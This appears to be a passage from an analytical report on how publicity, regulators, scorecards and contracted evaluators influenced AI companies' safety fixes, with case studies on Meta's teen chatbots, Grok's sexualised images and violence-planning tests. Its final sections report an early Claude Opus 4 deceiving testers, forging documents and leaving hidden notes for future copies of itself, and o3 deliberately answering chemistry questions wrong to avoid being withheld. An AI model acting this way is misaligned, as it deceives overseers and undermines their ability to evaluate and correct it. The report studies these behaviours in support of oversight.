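Meta also faced bad publicity in the same month as *Fake Friend*, and the reason for its first response is clearer. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that an internal Meta document on what the company's chatbots could say allowed them to engage children in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages allowing this after Reuters asked about them.

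Meta itself said the journalists' questions prompted the change, which is stronger evidence of cause than anything in OpenAI's case. Meta also acted before the story appeared, as IBM seems to have done before *Gender Shades* came out. But Meta changed a written policy, and Reuters' report did not include a later test of whether the chatbots behaved differently.

Changes to the chatbots followed about two weeks later. On 28 August Common Sense Media published a test in which Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram and Facebook, had helped plan suicide in chats with teenagers' accounts. The next day Meta said it was training its systems not to discuss self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or potentially inappropriate romance with teenagers. It said it would direct them to expert help instead and limit which AI characters they could use. Meta described these as interim measures.

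A company is unlikely to plan and begin retraining its models overnight, so Meta had probably started work earlier, either after Reuters' questions or when Common Sense Media told it about the results. Officials had also intervened before Meta responded. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after Reuters' story, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies on 25 August to warn them about harm to children. The speed of Meta's response suggests that publicity mattered, at least by prompting the senator's investigation, but the effect of the Common Sense Media test can't be separated from the effects of Reuters' reporting and the officials' actions.

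Common Sense Media's November study of four chatbots, including Meta AI, came closest to a retest. It found improvements consistent with Meta having kept its promise, but competitors that had not had Meta's scandal also improved, so some of the improvements may have come from pressure on the whole industry. Because the study did not repeat the August conversations, it can't show how much Meta AI itself had improved.

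Meta's promises in August 2025 did not cover violence. In March 2026 CCDH and the broadcaster CNN published tests of ten chatbots, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026), Meta AI helped plan a violent attack in almost every exchange. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that by August 2026 a court in New Mexico had ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving chatbots.

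## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Researchers testing ChatGPT and Meta AI had to make up teenage users because people's real conversations with chatbots are private. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies publicly to anyone who mentions @Grok in a post on X, the social network xAI owns. When users began asking it to undress people in photographs in late December 2025, outsiders could count the images it posted without writing any test prompts.

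X restricted Grok's account twice by the middle of January 2026. Outside checks found far fewer sexualised images there afterwards, but the Grok app and website kept producing them. Several governments intervened during the same fortnight, so the effect of the publicity is hard to isolate.

### How the images spread

In August 2025 xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" that could generate full nudity on Grok's website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 29 December X began offering users a feature for altering real photographs, according to a report on Newswav. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests to Grok rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million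 images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

Many of the requests concerned other people's photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (Reuters, published by Aaj News, 2026) describes a musician in Rio de Janeiro who posted a picture of herself in bed with her cat on New Year's Eve. The next day she saw strangers asking Grok to strip her down to a bikini. She thought little of it because she assumed Grok would refuse.

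The company first responded by warning users. On 3 January Musk wrote that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. As criticism grew, X admitted to "lapses in safeguards", according to CREATe, a university research centre, but it did not restrict the feature until 8 January.

### Counting the images

AI Forensics published the first large count on 5 January. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes two collections, both from 25 December to 1 January. One held 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok for any reason, and at least a quarter of them asked for an image. The other held 20,000 images that the account had posted. An AI model sorted the images, and Bouchaud checked 100 of them by hand. The widely repeated figure of 53% is the share of the 20,000 images, not of the 50,000 posts, that showed someone in minimal attire, such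 as underwear or a bikini. AI Forensics' own later brief describes all 50,000 posts as prompts for images, although they were collected for mentioning @Grok for any reason.

Two days later, Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours.

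The best-known estimates came out on 22 January. Conger and colleagues, writing for the New York Times, used two AI models to examine 525,000 images and then checked a selection by hand. CCDH, the campaign group that had tested ChatGPT the previous summer, drew a random sample of 20,000 images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH used AI to help it judge which were sexualised, counted 12,995 (65%), and applied that share to all 4.6 million images from the period, which gave an estimate of 3,002,712 sexualised images.

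| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of images examined | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
| What counted | Anyone in minimal attire | Sexualised images of women | Anyone in a sexual pose, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in suggestive fluid |
| Share that counted | 53% | At least 41% | 65% |
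| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The results are closer than they look in the bottom rows. Women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire in AI Forensics' collection, so about 43% of its images showed women dressed that way, which is very close to the New York Times figure. According to Newswav, CCDH's total included almost two million images of women, again a little over 40% of all images. CCDH's headline number is larger mainly because it also counted men and children.

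CCDH's 65% has a margin of error of less than one percentage point because it comes from a random sample of 20,000. The definition of a sexualised image matters far more, because it included pictures of people in swimsuits whether or not they had agreed to them. The estimate of three million sexualised images may therefore include some made with consent. Bouchaud offers indirect evidence on consent. About 95% of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and in nearly all of those the person summoning Grok had not written the original post. But these figures cover every kind of request, including ordinary questions.

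The estimate for children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled that up to about 23,000. Because the count is so small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Judging age from a picture adds more doubt. Bouchaud examined the youngest-looking people in AI Forensics' 20,000 images by hand and found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, less than a third of CCDH's count. However, his images came from slightly earlier, and he did not claim they were representative.

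Later accounts sometimes present CCDH's estimate as more certain than it was. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. CCDH's figure was a central estimate rather than a minimum, and its category of sexualised images is not the same as the legal category of child sexual abuse material. Even on the lowest reading, Grok produced thousands of sexualised images of children in under two weeks.

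### The two restrictions

X's announcements reached Europe a calendar day later than the United States, which probably explains why sources give two dates for each.

| Restriction | Where it applied | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying users could create images (8 or 9 January) | The @Grok account on X | Subscribers could still undress people, and the website remained free |
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing (14 or 15 January) | The @Grok account on X, for all users | The app and website still made sexual images |
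| Further limits where such images are illegal (announced with the second restriction) | Countries that X did not name | The same requests in other countries |

The first restriction reduced the number of images but didn't change what Grok would generate for paying users. AI Forensics found that verified users, who pay for their status, had made 22% of the images before the restriction and virtually all of them afterwards. If subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody new had signed up, the restriction would have removed about 78% of the images, harmless and harmful alike. AI Forensics accused X of making money from the restriction instead of removing the capability. Futurism pointed out that the web version still produced extremely graphic images for free.

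The second restriction dealt with the behaviour itself, but only in one place. Grok is the name of both a model and several products that send requests to it. When someone mentions @Grok on X, software passes the request and the photograph to the model and publishes the result as a reply. A developer can add a check at any step. The check can refuse requests from people who don't pay, screen the text for instructions to remove clothing, or inspect the finished picture before it is posted.

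A request typed into the Grok app takes a different route and does not pass through those checks. To cover both routes, the developer would have to install the checks on each one, place them beside the model where every request passes, or retrain the model to refuse. X and xAI did not answer reporters' questions about what they had changed. The difference between the products suggests that they added checks to the public account and left the model mostly unchanged.

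Conger and colleagues found that after the block took effect, Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

### What AI Forensics found in mid-January

When AI Forensics measured the public account again on 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. This is the best evidence that X made a change with a meaningful effect, because it compares the same measure for the same account and is based on real users' requests. The brief gives no sample size for the second measurement, but a fall of more than 40 percentage points would be very unlikely to occur by chance in any sample of a few hundred images.

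However, the fall was measured before X announced the block, or on the same day at the latest. X may have switched on its filter before announcing it. Alternatively, the paying users who remained may have asked for different things. For that to explain the whole fall, less than 10% of subscribers' images would have to have been of this kind all along, compared with about 65% of everyone else's. That seems unlikely, but some users may also have become more cautious after two weeks of headlines and Musk's warning.

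On 19 January AI Forensics looked at 2,000 user conversations with Grok on its app and website, rather than through its public account. Desmarais reports in *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that an "overwhelming" majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Some contained deepfakes of politicians, and AI Forensics reported others to the French authorities because the people in them looked like minors. The brief does not explain how the group chose the conversations, so the finding shows what the app and website would still produce, not how often people used them that way. The majority would also have included adult images of invented people, which xAI openly offered.

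The next day, Desmarais, a journalist at Euronews, asked Grok for a sexual image. It refused, and its reply stated that xAI had blocked such pictures of real people. A chatbot's description of its own rules is poor evidence, since the model may have no information about the filters around it or may repeat news reports. Reuters got a very different result a week later.

### Reuters' two batches

Nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain, six men and three women, gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked it for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, and often added that the person had not agreed. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the details.

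| | 14 to 16 January | 27 and 28 January |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 55 | 43 |
| Sexualised images produced | 45 (82%) | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17 of the 45, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. One reporter told Grok that a colleague was self-conscious because he had been abused as a child, and Grok produced more images of him. Across both batches, Grok failed to produce the requested image 24 times, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of those cases. The other cases included error messages, requests that got no response, and pictures of somebody else.

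Reuters had asked X for comment five days before the second batch, but it could not tell whether the company had quietly improved the product by then. The share of prompts that produced an image fell by 14.4 percentage points, from 81.8% to 67.4%, which is too small a fall to rule out chance in a standard comparison of two proportions. The two batches together produced 74 images from 98 prompts, or 75.5%. If that had been Grok's true rate throughout, the standard error of the difference between the batches would be about 8.8 points, and the observed fall is 1.64 times that. Chance would produce a gap at least as wide as the observed one, in either direction, about one time in ten (p = 0.10), while researchers conventionally want less than one in twenty.

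The figures are compatible with anything from a fall of about 32 percentage points to a rise of about 3. Reuters would have needed around 140 prompts in each batch to have a good chance of detecting a real fall from 82% to 67%. Some prompts also followed one another in the same conversation, so the true uncertainty is greater than calculated here.

Both batches came after X announced the block, so they can't show what the block achieved. They also don't contradict AI Forensics, because Reuters acknowledged that the public account was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale. The Reuters test measured whether the chatbot would still comply when someone pushed it. It complied most of the time, two weeks after the announcement, which officials had welcomed.

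The reporters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. The fault could therefore be fixed with technology that competitors already used. But comparing Grok with these competitors doesn't help to estimate the effect of publicity, because they already refused such requests and so had no similar fault that they might have fixed without a scandal.

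### What officials did

Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in the UK. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases it can ask a court to have a service blocked.

| January 2026 | Press and researchers | Officials | X and Musk |
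|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | | France opens an investigation | |
| 3rd | Reuters' first story is in circulation | | Musk warns users |
| 5th | AI Forensics publishes its count | Ofcom contacts X | |
| 7th | Bloomberg reports Oh's hourly count | | |
| 8th–9th | | The European Commission orders X to keep its Grok documents; Ofcom's deadline expires | Image creation for paying users only |
| 12th | | Ofcom opens its investigation; Indonesia and Malaysia have blocked Grok | |
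| 14th–15th | | California opens an investigation | Block on revealing clothing |
| 22nd | The New York Times and CCDH publish their estimates | | |
| 26th | | The European Commission opens its investigation | |

The Philippines blocked Grok too. It and Malaysia lifted their blocks after X's mid-January announcement. Ofcom called the new measures "a welcome development" but kept its investigation open, while the European Commission was more guarded and said it would assess the changes carefully. Reuters' first batch of tests, under way that same week, suggests that the governments that lifted their blocks gave up some of their leverage by relying on a promise. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California's attorney general ordered the company to stop generating explicit images without consent.

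The formal investigations have moved slowly. In February and March, Ofcom's own researchers tested X, and Grok on X, from accounts that Ofcom controlled (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). In May, X promised Ofcom that it would review reports of hate and terrorist content faster, but that promise was separate from the Grok investigation (Figueiredo, 2026).

Ofcom's latest update on the case came on 14 October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok and that the investigation had moved on to deciding whether X had met its duties. Ofcom's own case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), instead says that Ofcom found accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and that X closed the gap. This fault was "not directly related" to the reports about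 Grok.

Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. It was still gathering evidence and had not yet issued a provisional finding. The page gives no figures on how often Grok still made sexualised images. Ofcom promised another update before the end of the year.

The European Commission had not announced a decision by early December either. Its case is based on the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published assessed Grok. That same week, an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect. She asks whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce the existing one.

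### Which pressure moved the company

Commentators at the time credited officials with prompting X's restrictions. Tsimitakis (2026), in *X Restricts AI Image Tools After EU Pressure Over Sexualised Deepfakes*, named European regulators, and *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, pointed to the investigations by Ofcom, California and others. Both rely on timing, which is weak evidence here because critical stories and official demands arrived within days of each other. X gave no reason that would show which of them prompted the restrictions. xAI answered several requests for comment with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies."

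Still, bad publicity alone would probably have achieved less. Many of the customers who might otherwise have complained or left were making the images. X was also not losing its audience. On 6 January its head of product wrote that engagement over four days had been the highest in the company's history, though he did not mention the images and other news may have contributed.

The company also had no record of yielding to outside researchers. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over an earlier study of X. A court dismissed the case, but his appeal was still pending when CCDH counted Grok's images. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X had blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into sexualised AI images on the platform. OpenAI, by contrast, thanked its critics when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o.

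Officials could penalise X in ways that critics couldn't. The first restriction came just before Ofcom's deadline, and the second came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation, when Grok was already unavailable in two countries. Neither coincidence is proof by itself, but together with X's weak commercial reasons to act, they make it more likely than not that official threats determined the timing.

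The second restriction is consistent with fear of either bad publicity or fines, since both would have led the company to fix the public account first. The restriction covered that account, where everyone could see the images and where British and European platform law clearly applied. It left out the app and website, where the images were private and the law was weaker. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, and AI Forensics wrote that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own apps.

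The two pressures were also connected. Ofcom wrote that its investigation followed "widespread reports" about Grok, so without the press the regulator might have acted later or not at all. Publicity probably mattered most by bringing in people with the power to punish the company, and it did so within days.

The counts of sexualised images had less influence on the restrictions than their fame suggests. The New York Times and CCDH published theirs a week after the second restriction, so neither count could have prompted it. AI Forensics published its count on the day Ofcom first contacted X, after victims and reporters had shown that the problem existed. Its figures may have added to the pressure over the following days, and the later estimates may have strengthened the case for the Commission's investigation, which opened four days after they appeared. There is little evidence that evaluators,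 as distinct from reporters and victims, caused the changes to Grok.

The repair to X's age checks is the only change with a documented cause. Ofcom states that X made it immediately in response to concerns the regulator had raised. X had good reason to act quickly, since Ofcom then stopped pursuing that part of the case. The January headlines were about a different fault, so they are unlikely to have prompted the repair, which did not help the people whose photographs Grok had altered.

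## Tests and scorecards that compare several companies

When Reuters sent the prompts it had tried on Grok to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three refused. When a competitor passes the same test, it is harder for a developer that failed to argue convincingly that the technology is immature or that any chatbot would have done the same. Customers who dislike the result can also switch to the competitor.

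Some comparisons test how products behave, while others, usually called scorecards, rate companies on what they publish or how they manage risk. Developers seem to care how they compare. *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts* (Ticong, 2026) reports that contractors for Meta used fake teenage accounts to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters.

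A competitor's success on a test doesn't always mean that others could match it cheaply. When NewsGuard, which rates news sources, tested whether AI products would repeat false claims, Amazon's voice assistant Alexa+ repeated none. An Amazon executive explained that the company had partnered with the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 local newspapers, among others. A small developer might not be able to afford such partnerships.

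### Ten chatbots asked about planning violence

In November and December 2025, CNN and CCDH tested ten chatbots using accounts registered to 13-year-old boys. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* describes 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. The prompts contained clues to the user's motives, such as racist or anti-Semitic language.

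CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their answers. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. The other six were ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika. Character.AI also encouraged violence in seven cases. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused more often than they helped. Only Claude consistently tried to talk the user out of an attack, doing so in 76% of its answers.

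With 18 scenarios, the three-point gap between Meta AI and Perplexity could easily be due to chance, but the gap between either of them and Claude is far too wide for that.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) petition *AI companies must stop putting people at risk*, which is based on the study, argues, "The safeguards to stop this already exist." Claude's results support that, at least for conversations like these. They don't show how often the safeguards also block harmless questions. To measure that, testers would have to ask each chatbot harmless questions on the same subjects and count the refusals. Claude's lead may not last. *Chatbots encouraged ‘teens’ to plan shootings in study* (Hart, 2026) reports that CCDH itself doubted whether Claude would do as well again.

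The companies' replies varied a good deal in what they committed to:

- **Meta** told CNN that it had implemented a "fix", according to the Canadian technology site MobileSyrup. That could mean anything from a filter for the prompts in the study to retraining the model.
- **Microsoft** said new safety features had improved Copilot's answers.
- **Google and OpenAI** pointed to newer models. This may well have been true, since at least two months had passed since the tests, but developers release models so often that they could say the same after almost any published test.
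- **Character.AI** said its platform carries disclaimers that all conversations are fictional, as IBTimes UK reported. A disclaimer doesn't alter what the chatbot says, and the company did not present it as a change.

Only a retest could show whether Meta's fix worked or whether the newer models were safer, and CCDH does not appear to have run one. In October 2026, its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, still told New York City councillors that eight in ten chatbots helped plan attacks, according to *Center for Countering Digital Hate Tells New York City Council* (2026). By then the tests were at least nine months old, and the developers had probably updated or replaced most of the models.

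A later Christchurch Call Foundation comparison of 11 chatbots can't fill the gap because it examined how they respond while someone's motivation to do harm is still developing, whereas CCDH's invented users were already planning attacks. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviews Mackenzie Rice of the foundation, which works against violent extremism online. The foundation's judges often disagreed about where venting becomes dangerous, so a model failed a scenario if most judges failed it.

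### A government test that ranked nobody

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026 for *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). Investigators asked two of the chatbots for help with a bombing and two for help with an attack on the electrical grid.

Every chatbot's safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending the account. The investigators got past all of them with common techniques, and each chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. GAO confirmed with experts that the plans were viable. According to GAO, the information was not new, but the chatbots assembled in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months.

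Claude had mostly refused to help CCDH's invented teenagers, but it failed GAO's test along with the others. These results are compatible because GAO set out to defeat the safeguards. Passing one test does not show that a company would pass another in which the testers try harder to get past its safeguards.

GAO's report puts little competitive pressure on any of the four companies. GAO labeled the results A to D without disclosing which letter stands for which company, so customers can't use them to choose a safer product. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran the experiment only once with each chatbot. GAO also gave the chatbots different tasks, so naming the companies would not have produced a fair ranking. All four chatbots failed, so none could serve as an example to the others.

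Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems and expand their safeguards. All four said they had made improvements since the spring. GAO has not published a retest to confirm this.

OpenAI announced a more specific change on 30 October, two weeks after GAO completed its report but before the report was public. Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) says the company planned new limits on what ChatGPT tells users about violence and weapons. GAO's report includes comments from OpenAI, so the company knew about the test when it made the announcement.

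But OpenAI had another strong reason to act. According to the CCDH summary in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, OpenAI staff had flagged a suspect's use of ChatGPT before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and the company had banned the account without telling the police. In the same October post, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in three months. Those referrals respond more directly to the criticism over Tumbler Ridge than to anything in GAO's or CCDH's tests.

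### Stanford's transparency index

The best-known scorecard of company practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team from Stanford, MIT and Princeton launched in 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, on which companies build many products. Developers are scored on 100 questions about what they disclose, for example on training data, the model's risks and how people use it, with one point for each satisfactory disclosure. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) states that the index aims to encourage developers to disclose more.

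| Score out of 100 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 40 |

All eight developers that the team scored in both 2023 and 2024 improved, by 19 points on average. Some of this improvement clearly came from the index itself. In 2023 the researchers searched for public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the average company disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to 16.6 of the 100 questions. Few of the changes to chatbots' behaviour have such a clear cause. The team was more cautious, and credited the index in combination with other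 efforts.

In December 2025 the average score fell to 40. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) concludes that the earlier progress has deteriorated. A post on the programmers' site DEV Community, *Do know about the AI transparency index?*, calls the lower scores of Meta, Mistral and OpenAI "a choice", because these companies have whole teams working on policy.

The 18-point fall in the average overstates how much individual companies changed. The five companies that left the index after 2024 had averaged 63 points, while the four that joined, DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney, averaged 22. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell 6 points, from 55 to 49.

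Even the 6-point fall may not mean that the nine companies disclosed less. The team changed the questions in 2025 and, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), set stricter standards for several of them, so a company that published the same information in both years could have lost points. Meta's 29-point fall and Mistral's 37-point fall probably do reflect less disclosure, since IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16 under the same new rules.

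### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades a wider range of practices. For its AI Safety Index, a panel of outside experts reviews what each company has published and its answers to a questionnaire, then grades the company from A to F on subjects such as risk assessment and preparation for AI that surpasses human abilities.

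Grades in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index rose between the first edition, in December 2024, and the third, a year later. OpenAI went from D+ to C+, Google DeepMind from D+ to C, Anthropic from C to C+ and Meta from F to D. The institute revised its criteria and some members of the grading panel changed, so part of the rise may be due to changes in how the companies were graded.

It is hard to find a company that publicly credits the index with a particular change. Meta published a framework for managing severe risks in February 2025, two months after receiving an F, but an earlier promise explains the timing better than the grade does. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies had promised governments that they would publish such frameworks by the next summit, which was also in February 2025.

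The index's second edition, in July 2025, praised OpenAI as the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. According to the index, OpenAI published the policy because of press reports about the restrictive agreements it had asked departing staff to sign.

### The missing model cards

Critics can also compare companies informally, by pointing out that one has not published something its competitors routinely publish. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. In 2023, Google and other developers had promised the White House that they would publish reports on significant new models.

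Journalists noticed the missing card within days. Google replied that the model was still experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. But it published one on 16 April, about two months before general release. The criticism probably led Google to publish early, although it may have finished the card sooner than expected.

The card was only six pages long, and policy researchers complained that it omitted the results of tests for dangerous capabilities under Google's own safety framework. Google had published those results by June, when it released the finished model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google said it was meeting them.

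Google's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, came out that November with a model card and a report on its dangerous-capability tests. This was a clear improvement on the spring, but by then the European Union and California had passed laws requiring such documents, so the improvement can't be credited to the critics alone.

xAI followed a similar course. It missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a finished safety framework, then released Grok 4 on 9 July without a model card. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it by name, which employees of competing companies rarely do. On 20 August xAI published both a framework and a card. Three weeks earlier it had agreed to follow the safety chapter of a European code of practice that calls for similar documents, so the code may have mattered as much as the criticism.

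xAI's documents got better while some of the behaviour they measured got worse. When it released Grok 4.1 in November, it published a model card promptly. The card gave a sycophancy rate of about 0.2, compared with 0.07 for Grok 4. The next month, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs.

### Whether scorecards change what they measure

The clearest responses to scorecards and to complaints about model cards have been new documents, probably because a policy team can write a missing document in weeks without changing the model. Reducing a model's sycophancy takes retraining and may annoy customers. George Washington University's *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025) describes a study that compared the published policies of the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with their practice, partly by questioning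 the chatbots. The study found a "striking disconnect" between the two.

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* argues that disclosure helps people outside the companies, since policymakers need the information to write sensible rules and consumers need it to seek redress. Without the Grok 4.1 card, for example, outsiders would have had to discover the model's increase in sycophancy for themselves. But no scorecard guarantees that anyone will act on the information.

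Companies can also publish just enough to earn a point. The transparency index team expected that its questions would need to change, and in 2025 it made several of them stricter so that a disclosure had to be useful to count. Companies now have a harder time earning points with empty statements, but scores from different years are difficult to compare. The team could have avoided much of this difficulty by scoring a few companies on both the old and new questions in 2025.

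Meta's scores of 54, 60 and then 31 fit the idea that companies relax once attention moves on, but Amazon lost only 2 of the 29 points it had gained, despite the stricter questions. Three editions with two sets of questions don't provide enough evidence to say which company is more typical.

Five of the largest American developers ranked in the middle of the 2025 index, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* proposes that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking mostly puts pressure on well-known companies near the bottom. The rise in scores from 2023 to 2024 is consistent with this. OpenAI started near the top and gained one point, while AI21 Labs and Amazon started with the lowest scores of the eight companies and gained 50 and 29 points, though those two also had the most room to improve.

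The prospect of a low rank evidently doesn't motivate every company to disclose more. xAI and Midjourney shared last place in 2025 with 14 points each, and Mistral's score fell almost as low. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, not on industry-wide incentives.

The kind of customers each company has may explain part of the difference. The top three companies in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which often have to account for the software they buy. Midjourney sells largely to individuals, who are less likely to ask where the training data came from. The index's makers don't expect publicity alone to close the gap, and the 2025 paper calls for stronger government measures where information is still missing.

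## Evaluators who work with the developers

Scorecards mostly grade what companies publish, but contracted evaluators, who test a model by agreement with its developer, can also see some of what the company keeps private. They sometimes get access to a model before its release. If they find a fault at that stage, the developer can fix it before it hurts anyone. In return, the developer usually gets a say in what the evaluators make public.

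### How the arrangement works

The developer normally chooses the evaluator. With no standard contract to start from, the two negotiate which version of the model to test, what to look for and how long the work will take. Brundage and colleagues describe the agreements as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

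Before a launch, the developer typically gives the evaluator access to an unfinished version of the model through the API, sometimes with the filters off so that the evaluator can see how the model behaves without them. The evaluator tests the model and sends the developer its findings. The developer then writes the system card, which usually includes a short section on the outside findings alongside its own results. Some evaluators also publish a fuller account, if their agreement allows it.

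Outside evaluators can have too little time to reach a conclusion before a model is released. In late January 2026 Anthropic gave early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive the people they work for. According to the system card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but it thought the results showed little because the model so often remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Designing better tests would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal verdict. Anthropic released the model in early February.

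Readers of a system card often can't tell how much weight an outside finding deserves. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. They propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they call the peak of current practice, an evaluator relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible.

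### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

In the spring of 2025 Anthropic asked Apollo to test an early version of Claude Opus 4. Apollo gives a model a goal and then puts it in an invented situation where deceiving people would help it reach that goal. The early version deceived people more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. For example, it forged legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these efforts would probably have failed in practice, but it still wrote that "we advise against deploying this model either internally or externally". Anthropic published the advice in its May 2025 system card.

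Anthropic did not release that version. Its own testers had also noticed that the model readily obeyed harmful instructions in a system prompt, and Anthropic attributed much of the behaviour to this. It traced the fault partly to a set of training examples it had accidentally left out, and trained later versions to resist such instructions. Anthropic said the final model was substantially better on the behaviours Apollo had found, but still imperfect.

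The system card reports no Apollo test of the final model, and Anthropic based its claim of improvement mainly on its own tests. If Apollo had run the same scenarios on the final version, readers would have had independent evidence of how much the extra training achieved. Apollo's influence is also uncertain, because Anthropic had seen similar behaviour itself and would probably have kept training the model anyway. Still, a problem is harder to dismiss when a second team reaches the same conclusion.

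Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing such unflattering advice. It could probably have left the advice out, and outsiders would have had no way to know.

### Training a model not to act covertly

In September 2025 Apollo and OpenAI published a study that measured the same behaviour before and after a change to the model. They wanted to reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. In one test, a model comes across a document suggesting that its developer won't release it if it does too well at chemistry. OpenAI's o3 sometimes responded by getting chemistry questions wrong on purpose.

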